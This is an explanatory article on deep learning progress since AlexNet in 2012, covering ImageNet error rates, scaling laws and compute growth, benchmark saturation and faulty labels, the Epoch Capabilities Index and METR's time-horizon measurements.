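# Deep learning progress since 2012 and the role of corporate research investment

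## What changed in 2012, and how is progress since then measured?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that trains neural networks with many layers to do tasks such as recognizing images, writing text and playing games. Researchers had tried the approach for decades with mixed results. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the next year's entrants adopted its method. AI systems have scored higher every year since. The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, statistics from the research group Epoch AI, updated in November 2026. Large technology companies now train most of the biggest models. Their spending, the computation and the resulting abilities have grown at very different rates, so one has to measure each separately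 to judge what the spending achieved.

### Neural networks and graphics chips

A neural network is a mathematical function made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. In an image recognizer, the first layer takes in the pixel values and the last layer gives a probability for each possible label. The weights, or parameters, determine how the network turns pixel values into probabilities. They start out random, so the untrained network's answers are random too.

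Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers. The Computer History Museum's *How Do Neural Network Systems Work?* gives the example of photographs that people have labeled "cat" or "not cat". A program runs a photograph through the network and compares the output with the label. It then works backwards from the last layer to the first, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that this procedure, called backpropagation, could train networks with several layers, which earlier researchers had found no good way to do. The program repeats the cycle for the whole collection, often dozens of times. After enough repetitions, the network should also give the right answer for new photographs.

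Almost all of this work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices), and most of the individual multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip can do them at the same time. An ordinary processor has a few fast cores, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers designed to calculate the many pixels of a 3D scene at once, has hundreds or thousands of slower cores that together multiply matrices faster. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained one type of network up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core processor. The chipmaker Nvidia had made such experiments easier to program in 2007 by releasing CUDA, a system for running general calculations on its graphics chips.

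### The 2012 ImageNet contest

Networks also needed examples to learn from. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist now at Stanford, began assembling ImageNet in 2006, a collection of photographs from the internet that paid online workers sorted into categories. It grew to over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories. An annual contest that began in 2010 used about 1.2 million of these images, in 1,000 categories, for training and tested every team on the same separate set of images.

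*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014) describes how the competition was scored. Each photograph had a single label even if it showed several things, so a program that answered "apple" for a picture of a strawberry and an apple could be marked wrong for a correct answer. The organizers therefore let each program name five categories per photograph and counted an error only when none matched the label. The top-5 error rate is the share of photographs with such an error.

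The best entry in the ImageNet competition had an error rate of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Both years' winners applied a trained classifier to features that researchers had designed by hand, such as descriptions of local edges and textures. In 2012 the best entry of that type had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters and learned its features directly from the pixels, had an error rate of 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that the jump equaled three to six years of progress at the earlier pace, depending on how one transforms the error rate.

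Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet with their adviser, Hinton. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), Krizhevsky trained the network on a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent a year adjusting and retraining it. Each training run took five to six days.

None of AlexNet's main components was new. Yann LeCun had shown much earlier that convolutional networks like AlexNet, which apply the same small set of weights to every part of an image, could read handwritten digits. A Swiss group had trained one on GPUs and won four image contests with it in 2011, though on much smaller collections of images. Hsu's explanation is that deep networks, a very large dataset and GPU computing each needed the other two. That is plausible, but a single contest entry cannot show how much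 each contributed. AlexNet's effect on other researchers was clear in the 2013 contest, which drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined. The vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks.

### Measuring abilities and measuring resources

ImageNet is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems used to compare systems. Benchmarks give exact, comparable numbers, but they become less useful as they saturate, meaning that the top scores approach the maximum. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate on ImageNet was 2.25% by 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human, and the organizers retired the classification contest. Newer benchmarks saturate sooner; Epoch AI finds that they tend to do so within one to three years.

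Models released years apart are hard to compare on a single test. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, solved 92% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, and 1% of those in a mock competition exam for strong high-school students. GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock exam in August 2025. Neither test alone shows how far apart the two models are.

A composite index tries to solve the problem by joining many benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI sets out, it assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

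$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(A - D)}}$$

where $A$ is the ability of the model, $D$ the difficulty of the benchmark, and $k$ a number for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer finds the values of $A$, $D$ and $k$ that best fit all known results together. Since many models have taken both an easy and a hard test, the overlaps tie the tests to each other.

If a hypothetical benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and $k$ = 0.15, and the best model's ability rises by 14 points a year from 122, the yearly scores are about 1%, 11%, 50%, 89% and 99%. Ability rises steadily, but someone who watched only this benchmark would see a slow start, two years of rapid gains, and then a slowdown.

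An index of this sort is based on the assumption that one general ability lies behind most scores. The evidence for that is fair. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different subject areas. The index still has the faults of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune a model for well-known tests, and a specialized model can score low despite excelling at its specialty. The units are also arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, a measure from the research organization METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The same improvement can therefore appear as a straight line on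 the index and as repeated doubling in the time horizon.

All of these numbers describe what AI systems can do. The resources behind them are training compute, chips, data, algorithms, money and researchers. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is the easiest to count. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates it in two ways, and AlexNet serves as an example of both:

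- From the hardware: two cards, each capable of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second, ran for about five and a half days. OpenAI assumes that they did useful work at a third of their top speed.
- From the network: each of 1.2 million images went through it 90 times, at 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps. One such step is two FLOP, and the backward pass of training triples the total.

Both methods give roughly 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. Estimates for most models can be off by a factor of two or three, but this matters little when comparing models whose totals differ by factors of thousands.

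Algorithmic progress has no natural unit, so researchers usually measure it by the compute it saves. A new method that reaches a given performance with a tenth of the training compute counts as tenfold progress. Money and researchers affect results less directly, through the chips and methods they make possible. More of any resource does not guarantee a better system. OpenAI notes that massive compute sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms.

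### Four shapes of growth

Disputes about the pace of AI are often about whether growth is linear or exponential. Linear growth adds the same amount every year (1, 2, 3, 4), while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor (1, 2, 4, 8). Growth is exponential when its doubling time is constant, so it can be slower than the everyday use of the word suggests. A savings account at 2% interest grows exponentially.

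Hyperbolic growth is faster than any exponential because the doubling time shrinks. In the simplest case, the quantity equals $a/(T - t)$, where $t$ is the current date and $T$ is a fixed future date. Each doubling then takes half the remaining time until $T$. If $T is ten years away, the quantity doubles after five years, again after two and a half more, and again after another year and a quarter. The formula reaches infinity at $T$, so any real trend must depart from this curve before then.

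An S-shaped (logistic) curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential, is steepest halfway up, and levels off as it approaches a ceiling. Percentage scores on a benchmark must eventually level off because they can't exceed 100%. Early data rarely show whether a curve is exponential or S-shaped, because the two differ visibly only once the S-shaped curve begins to flatten.

Researchers often plot growth on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. Hyperbolic growth still bends upwards, while an S-curve starts as a straight line and then flattens. Linear growth also flattens, even though it has not slowed down, so a flattening line is weak evidence of an approaching ceiling.

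A doubling time of $d$ months equals growth by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ a year.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | about 42 billion× |
| 6 months | 4× | about 1 million× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | about 33,000× |
| 24 months | 1.4× | 32× |

OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated a doubling time of about six months for 2010 to 2022. Over ten years, the faster rate produces about 40,000 times as much growth as the slower one. Compute growth depends on both spending and computing power per dollar, and their yearly growth factors multiply. If a company triples its spending on chips each year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power as the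 year before, its compute grows 4.5-fold each year.

### How compute relates to error

The link between compute and performance is a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, used this form for images, video and mathematics problems:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

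Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of error that is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct answer, such as the word that comes next in a text. $C$ is training compute and $C_0$ is a constant. $L_{\infty}$ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because some of what comes next in a text or an image is unpredictable. The second term is the part that falls as compute grows, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly it shrinks.

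In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated the exponent for language at about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%. They fitted their curve without an irreducible loss term, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

In a hypothetical example, the irreducible loss is 1, the reducible loss starts at 2, and $\alpha$ = 0.1. One laboratory multiplies its compute by four every year, while another adds three units every year.

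| Year | Compute, ×4 a year | Loss | Compute, +3 a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.74 | 4 | 2.74 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.52 | 7 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 64 | 2.32 | 10 | 2.59 |
| 4 | 256 | 2.15 | 13 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 2.00 | 16 | 2.52 |

The first laboratory removes 13% of the remaining reducible loss every year and needs a thousand times its original compute to halve the original amount. On a score that awards one point for each 13% cut, it would gain one point a year, while the second laboratory would nearly stall. Slow, steady gains in the score depend on exponential growth in compute under this formula. The real figures look similar at first sight. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI value has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while training compute has multiplied. But better algorithms and data also contributed to that rise, and the ECI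 does not measure loss.

The formula describes past training runs and isn't guaranteed to hold for others. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental settings. A small drop in loss can also matter more than it appears. Henighan and colleagues trained models to generate images, then trained them further to classify ImageNet photographs. Classification kept improving with model size even where the loss on generating images had almost reached its floor.

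## What curve did benchmark scores follow in deep learning's first years?

Between 2012 and about 2020, benchmark scores followed different curves in different fields. The ratings of game-playing programs rose in a roughly straight line. Scores in image and speech recognition jumped when deep learning arrived and kept improving, while scores on language tasks at first continued on their earlier trend. The shape of a curve also depends on the scale, so the same ImageNet results can look like slowing, steady or accelerating progress depending on how one expresses the error rate.

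### Games, speech and language

Chess and Go players have an Elo rating, a number that rises when they win and falls when they lose. If two players have the ratings $E_A$ and $E_B$, the first player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_A - E_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. Every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so when Elo rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

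The ratings of the best chess engines rose roughly linearly, apart from a jump in 2008 that came with faster hardware. Deep learning played no part in this rise. Giraffe, a deep learning engine from 2015, had a rating of about 2,400, which the best engines had reached in the late 1990s. Deep learning caught up only in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional engines. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo was far stronger than earlier programs, but it also ran on much more hardware and learned from more data. Its rating rose at best linearly as the hardware grew exponentially, so it is unclear whether AlphaGo was stronger than the trend would predict for a program with its resources.

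Speech recognition did have a clear break. Error rates on conversational speech had been leveling off until deep networks cut them sharply in 2011. By 2016, Microsoft's best system got 6.3% of the words wrong in Switchboard, a collection of recorded phone calls. The record in 2022 was 4.3%, according to a list that Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues compiled for the revised version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, a study of how performance depends on computing power.

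Language tasks showed no such break at first. On analogy questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, programs without deep learning had improved steadily until they matched the average applicant. An older statistical technique was still the best at recognizing paraphrases. Neural networks for answering questions appeared in 2014 and did no better than the existing trend.

Progress in translation was harder to judge. Researchers score translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much their words and phrases overlap with a human translator's. Google's 2016 neural system scored 40.4 from English to French and 26.3 from English to German. These scores were similar to those of older systems, although human raters clearly preferred the new translations to Google's previous ones. One explanation at the time was that deep learning suited images and sounds better than words and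 concepts.

Later results overturned that view, though it was reasonable given the data of 2016, before transformers existed. By 2022, transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, held both records in Thompson and colleagues' list, with 46.4 for French and 35.1 for German. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, wrote that deep learning had overtaken every other approach to translation almost everywhere. *State-of-the-Art*, a study of benchmarking culture, points out that developers could often compare their results favorably with human performance on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 vision and language benchmarks and found that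 progress was prone to unforeseen bursts.

### ImageNet on three scales

By 2017, some researchers thought that progress in image recognition was slowing. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) quotes François Chollet, then at Google, who believed that vision and speech had "entered diminishing returns territory" in 2016 and 2017. A 2017 survey of AI benchmarks at first reported a slowdown in image recognition because accuracy was rising by less each year, but its author then withdrew the claim. Accuracy is capped at 100%, so gains must shrink near that limit, however fast a system improves. The negative logarithm of the error rate has no such cap, and it had risen roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012.

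One can check this with the contest's winning top-5 error rates. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* gives the rates up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives the last two. The logarithm here has base 2, so an increase of 1 means the error rate has halved.

| Year | Error rate | Accuracy | log<sub>2</sub>(1/error) | Images per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 71.8% | 1.83 | 3.5 |
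| 2011 | 25.8% | 74.2% | 1.95 | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 83.6% | 2.61 | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 88.3% | 3.10 | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 3.90 | 14.9 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 96.4% | 4.81 | 28.0 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 97.8% | 5.47 | 44.4 |

Whether progress slowed, held steady or accelerated between 2012 and 2015 depends on the measure. AlexNet raised accuracy by 9.4 percentage points in 2012, while the 2015 winner raised it by 3.1. On the logarithmic scale, the 2015 winner made somewhat more progress than AlexNet (0.91 against 0.65). The number of images per error, which is the reciprocal of the error rate, nearly doubled in 2015.

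The logarithm of the error rate is the natural choice if each year's work removes a constant share of the remaining errors, as a scaling law predicts when compute grows exponentially and the error is still far above its floor. The reciprocal is more useful for knowing how long a system will run between mistakes. Even on the logarithmic scale, progress slowed after 2015, when the error fell by less than half in two years.

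AI Impacts used the same three scales to estimate how many years of earlier progress AlexNet's jump was worth:

- The raw error rate had fallen by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points, or 3.9 years' worth. One year had passed anyway, which leaves a jump of about three years.
- The logarithm had risen by 0.128 and then rose by 0.654. That is 5.1 years' worth, or a jump of about four years.
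- The number of images per error had risen by 0.33 and then rose by 2.22. That is 6.7 years' worth, or a jump of about six years.

All three estimates depend on the change between just two contests. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 27%, the jump in raw error would have equaled almost eight years of progress. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier trend entirely ambiguous.

The winning error rate fell by about a third a year between 2012 and 2017, compared with 9% between 2010 and 2011. Better methods may not explain all of the faster decline, since the contest also attracted more people. In 2014, 36 teams submitted 123 entries, up from 24 teams a year earlier.

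### How much compute each cut in error took

Steady progress on the logarithmic scale did not come at a steady price. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in the first version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, gathered 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and the recognition of names in text. For each area they compared the error rates of published models with the computing power used, and fitted a line of the form

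$$\log(1/\text{error}) = \alpha + \beta \log(\text{compute})$$

For ImageNet, $\beta$ was about 0.11, so compute grew with roughly the ninth power of performance, defined as 1/error. Halving the error rate therefore took 2<sup>9</sup>, or about 500, times as much compute. The 95% confidence interval was wide, running from the 7th to the 14th power, or from about 130 to 15,000 times as much compute. Compute explained 43% of the variation in performance.

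Statistical theory gives a lower minimum for the compute needed to halve prediction error. Error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes at least four times the data. Deep networks usually have more parameters than training examples, so the network must grow fourfold as well. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so it must increase at least sixteenfold. Thompson and colleagues saw some hope in the gap between 16 and 500 because it left room for more efficient methods.

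The 2022 revision covered 1,527 papers and estimated a higher compute requirement. The first version had counted the operations in a single pass through the network, while Thompson and colleagues now counted those in the whole training process. Halving the error rate took more than 5,000 times the compute, with a confidence interval of 1,500 to 17,500, and compute explained 71% of the variation. The sample was still small, with 80 models in the main estimate, because most of the 309 ImageNet papers they found did not report their computing needs.

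Experiments within a single family of networks often suggest that improvement takes less compute. For NASNet, a family that Google researchers designed with automated search, compute appeared to grow with performance to the power of only 5.3, so halving the error rate would take 40 times the compute. Thompson and colleagues respond that, at this rate, a NASNet with as much compute as the largest vision models should have an error rate of 6.85%, more than two points below the record, and nobody had built one. They suspect that small NASNets are unusually bad, which exaggerates the improvement from small to large. Their warning against extrapolating from small models is sensible, but comparing published models has its own problem, because later models had both more compute and better methods, and the two effects are hard to separate. When Thompson and colleagues added a time trend in their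 revision, they found that three years of better methods had the same effect as ten times the compute. Other researchers also found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen steeply, but matching an old result is easier than setting a record.

### The forecast of a 5% error rate

Thompson and colleagues used their line to predict what it would take to reach a 5% top-1 error rate on ImageNet. Top-1 error counts only a program's first answer, so this was a much harder target than the 5% that the contest winners had passed in 2015. In 2021, Thompson and colleagues wrote that a model would reach it by 2025 if gains continued at their past pace. They predicted that training the model would take 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. They did not expect anyone to pay this, and thought that either researchers would find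 more efficient methods or progress would stall.

The prediction was sensitive to the data and the choice of curve. In the 2022 revision, the requirement fell to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $1 billion, a hundredth of the previous year's estimate. A second curve, in which compute grows exponentially with performance, fitted the data about equally well but gave 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP and $100 trillion.

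Progress on the benchmark did stall. A model called CoCa set the record in 2022 with an error rate of 9.0%, and it still led the leaderboard in CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026) in May 2026. But the cost of computing is unlikely to be the main reason. The revision estimated that a 5% error rate would take 567 times the compute of the 2022 record. Epoch AI finds that compute for the largest language models grows fivefold a year, and at that rate a 567-fold increase takes about four years. Companies were willing to pay for that growth, but they spent the money on language models.

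No model on that leaderboard reached 5%, so the emissions forecast remains untested. It predicted that training one model would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month, which is about 4.4 million tons based on the city's 2023 total of 52.2 million. In IO+'s *AI could soon emit as much CO2 as New York*, the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao estimates that all AI systems together could emit between 32.6 and 79.7 million tons. That is comparable to the city's annual emissions.

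A better explanation for the stall is that many of ImageNet's labels are wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained a team to relabel all 50,000 images in the validation set, on which researchers usually report top-1 scores. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 8% because they named the wrong object and 4% because the image showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. One photograph of a sidewinder, an American snake, was labeled as a nearly identical Saharan viper until the team traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A third of the images also showed objects from several categories, but the original label named only one.

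An error rate of 5% allows 2,500 mistakes in 50,000 images. Since about 6,000 labels are wrong, a model could reach that rate only by giving at least 3,500 wrong answers that match the labels. Models already do this to some extent. EVA-02, the best model that Volkov and colleagues tested, scored 91% with the original labels. Their figures imply that it agreed with at least a third of the wrong labels on images that contained a valid object, presumably because it had learned the dataset's labeling patterns in training. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, gained five points when they corrected the labels, while EVA-02 gained almost nothing.

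Thompson and colleagues' line doesn't account for errors of this kind, so it can be extended to 5% or 1% as if every label were right. They correctly expected progress on ImageNet to stall, but they mistook the limit of the test for a limit of computing power. Progress stalled even though researchers remained interested in ImageNet. Top-1 accuracy on it is still the most commonly reported result in visual recognition, according to Volkov and colleagues.

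### How saturation bends a trend line

Faulty labels also flatten the curve on a logarithmic scale, which corrects for the ceiling at 100% accuracy but not for an unknown lower ceiling. Suppose that a system's true error rate halves every year, from 16% to 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%, and that faulty labels add three percentage points. The measured error rates are then 19%, 11%, 7%, 5% and 4%. They fall by 42% in the first year and by only 20% in the last, although the system improves at a constant rate.

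MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, may be an example. The best error rate was 0.7% to 0.8% in 1998 and about 0.4% five years later, but it took at least another decade to reach 0.21%. That is 21 errors on 10,000 test images, so a handful of ambiguous digits can determine the shape of the curve.

Saturation is common in language benchmarks too. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level that seems possible. They call it stagnation when the scores cluster at a low level, because a new kind of model may still score higher. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the expected random error, and found high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. Keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference, but only four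 of the benchmarks had secret questions. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated.

The count of 29 depends heavily on one assumption. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the random error as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. If the best model scores 92% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%, their index is 0.78 out of 1, which counts as high saturation. If they had used the full number of questions, the index would be practically zero. The ranking of benchmarks changed little when they varied this assumption, but most benchmarks moved to a different saturation category.

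Researchers usually respond to saturation with a harder test, on which scores start low again. Charts then show a plateau on the old test and a climb on the new one, even if the systems improved at the same rate throughout. The new test may also have more faulty labels than the old one. For ImageNet-Hard, a set of especially difficult images, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 42% to 48% of the five most accurate models' errors were on images with suspect labels. Composite indices such as the ECI avoid the break between tests, but the ECI's formula still assumes that a perfect model would score 100%.

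## Has progress since 2020 been linear, exponential or S-shaped?

Of the two main long-run measures of AI progress, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen linearly, while the time horizon of AI agents has grown exponentially. Both trends steepened in 2024, around the time developers began to train models to reason at length. Neither has leveled off, and newer models have passed the ceiling of an S-curve that researchers fitted in early 2026. The two measures agree closely, so whether progress looks linear or exponential depends largely on the units used.

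### How the ECI puts different tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI with about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Rearranging the index's formula shows how overlapping tests let a computer estimate abilities ($A$) and difficulties ($D$) together:

$$\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1 - \text{score}} = k(A - D)$$

Suppose $k$ = 1 for two benchmarks, and model X scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. The left side is then +1 for the easy benchmark and −1 for the hard one, so the hard benchmark is two units more difficult. Model Y has been tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50%, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Y is therefore one unit more able than X, and should score about 88% on the easy benchmark.

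Real scores never fit together this neatly, so any new model or benchmark can change the best fit and with it the scores of older models. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, which included some models from before 2023, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In the September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1. Shifts of one or two points equal a month or two of progress at the current pace, which hardly matters for a trend over several years but can change which model holds the record.

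### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person to complete. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether a solution is correct. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

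METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which relates the agent's chance of success $p$ to the human time $t$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1 - p} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The equation has the same form as the ECI's, but uses the logarithm of the horizon instead of ability and the logarithm of human time instead of difficulty. A hypothetical agent with a horizon of one hour and $\beta$ = 0.6 has a 65% chance of success on half-hour tasks, 35% on two-hour tasks and 23% on four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 12 minutes.

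A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and an agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. The human times are for people who are new to the project, such as freelancers, and someone who knows the code well would need less time. An agent's success rate can also vary widely between tasks close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

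### How fast the horizon has doubled

METR's first study, from March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR revised the estimate in January 2026 with *Time Horizon 1.1*, which used 228 tasks instead of 170. Of those tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first study.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
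|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The estimates since 2019 agree partly because METR reused the old measurements for models from before 2023. Growth looks faster in the more recent periods with either set of tasks, but the choice of tasks affects the estimates. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the line steeper even though the models had not changed. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. METR gives none for the period since 2024, which contains fewer models.

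The human times are another weak point. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, since multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The slope would change only if the error grew with the length of the task, for example because METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

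By early 2026, the best models were solving most of the tasks. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When an agent solves nearly all the tasks, a few long ones determine where the fitted curve crosses 50%. On May 8, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

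In June, METR (2026) tested another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The results and a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic were consistent with a model roughly on trend. This evidence is weaker than a measured horizon, because a model well above the trend might have passed the same tests.

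On November 20, METR published new evaluations of public models, with much longer tasks than before, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon, or the length of task that models can finish, is doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year.

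The new set also has tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend therefore applies to work that a program can check. Horizons for other kinds of work may be much shorter, and there is less evidence on how fast they grow.

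### Eight curves and four measures

Many curves can fit past data well, so a better test is how well they predict data that wasn't used to fit them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves this way on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index of WeirdML results, which test the writing of machine-learning code. A straight line on the logarithm of the time horizon means that the horizon itself is growing exponentially.

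The simplest of the eight curves was a single straight line. Another was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The other six curves were a line with at most one bend, a line with slight logarithmic acceleration, a quadratic curve, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola.

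For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later models. It then added the next model, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the data. The main measure was the typical error over the six months after each cut-off. To see how stable the ranking was, Epoch AI left out individual models or stretches of time and checked whether a different curve ranked first.

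The two separate lines best predicted the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves predicted each measure almost as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular shape.

Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. On this test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use other tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained them for such conditions. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a change of pace would also be hard to detect. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers can train models on the results, so the speed-up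 may not extend to work that is harder to check.

None of the eight curves Epoch AI compared was an S-curve. Two of them, the bent line and the separate lines, could in principle turn out flatter later on, but the rest kept a constant pace or accelerated. The comparison is therefore good evidence against a single straight line, though it did not directly test whether progress will level off.

### When the ECI sped up

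The highest ECI score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024 because of reasoning models. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year after GPT-4. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a similar change, from 8 to 15 points a year, but dated it to April 2024. The 90% interval for that date, March 2023 to August 2024, ended before the first reasoning model came out in September 2024. The same analysis found that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

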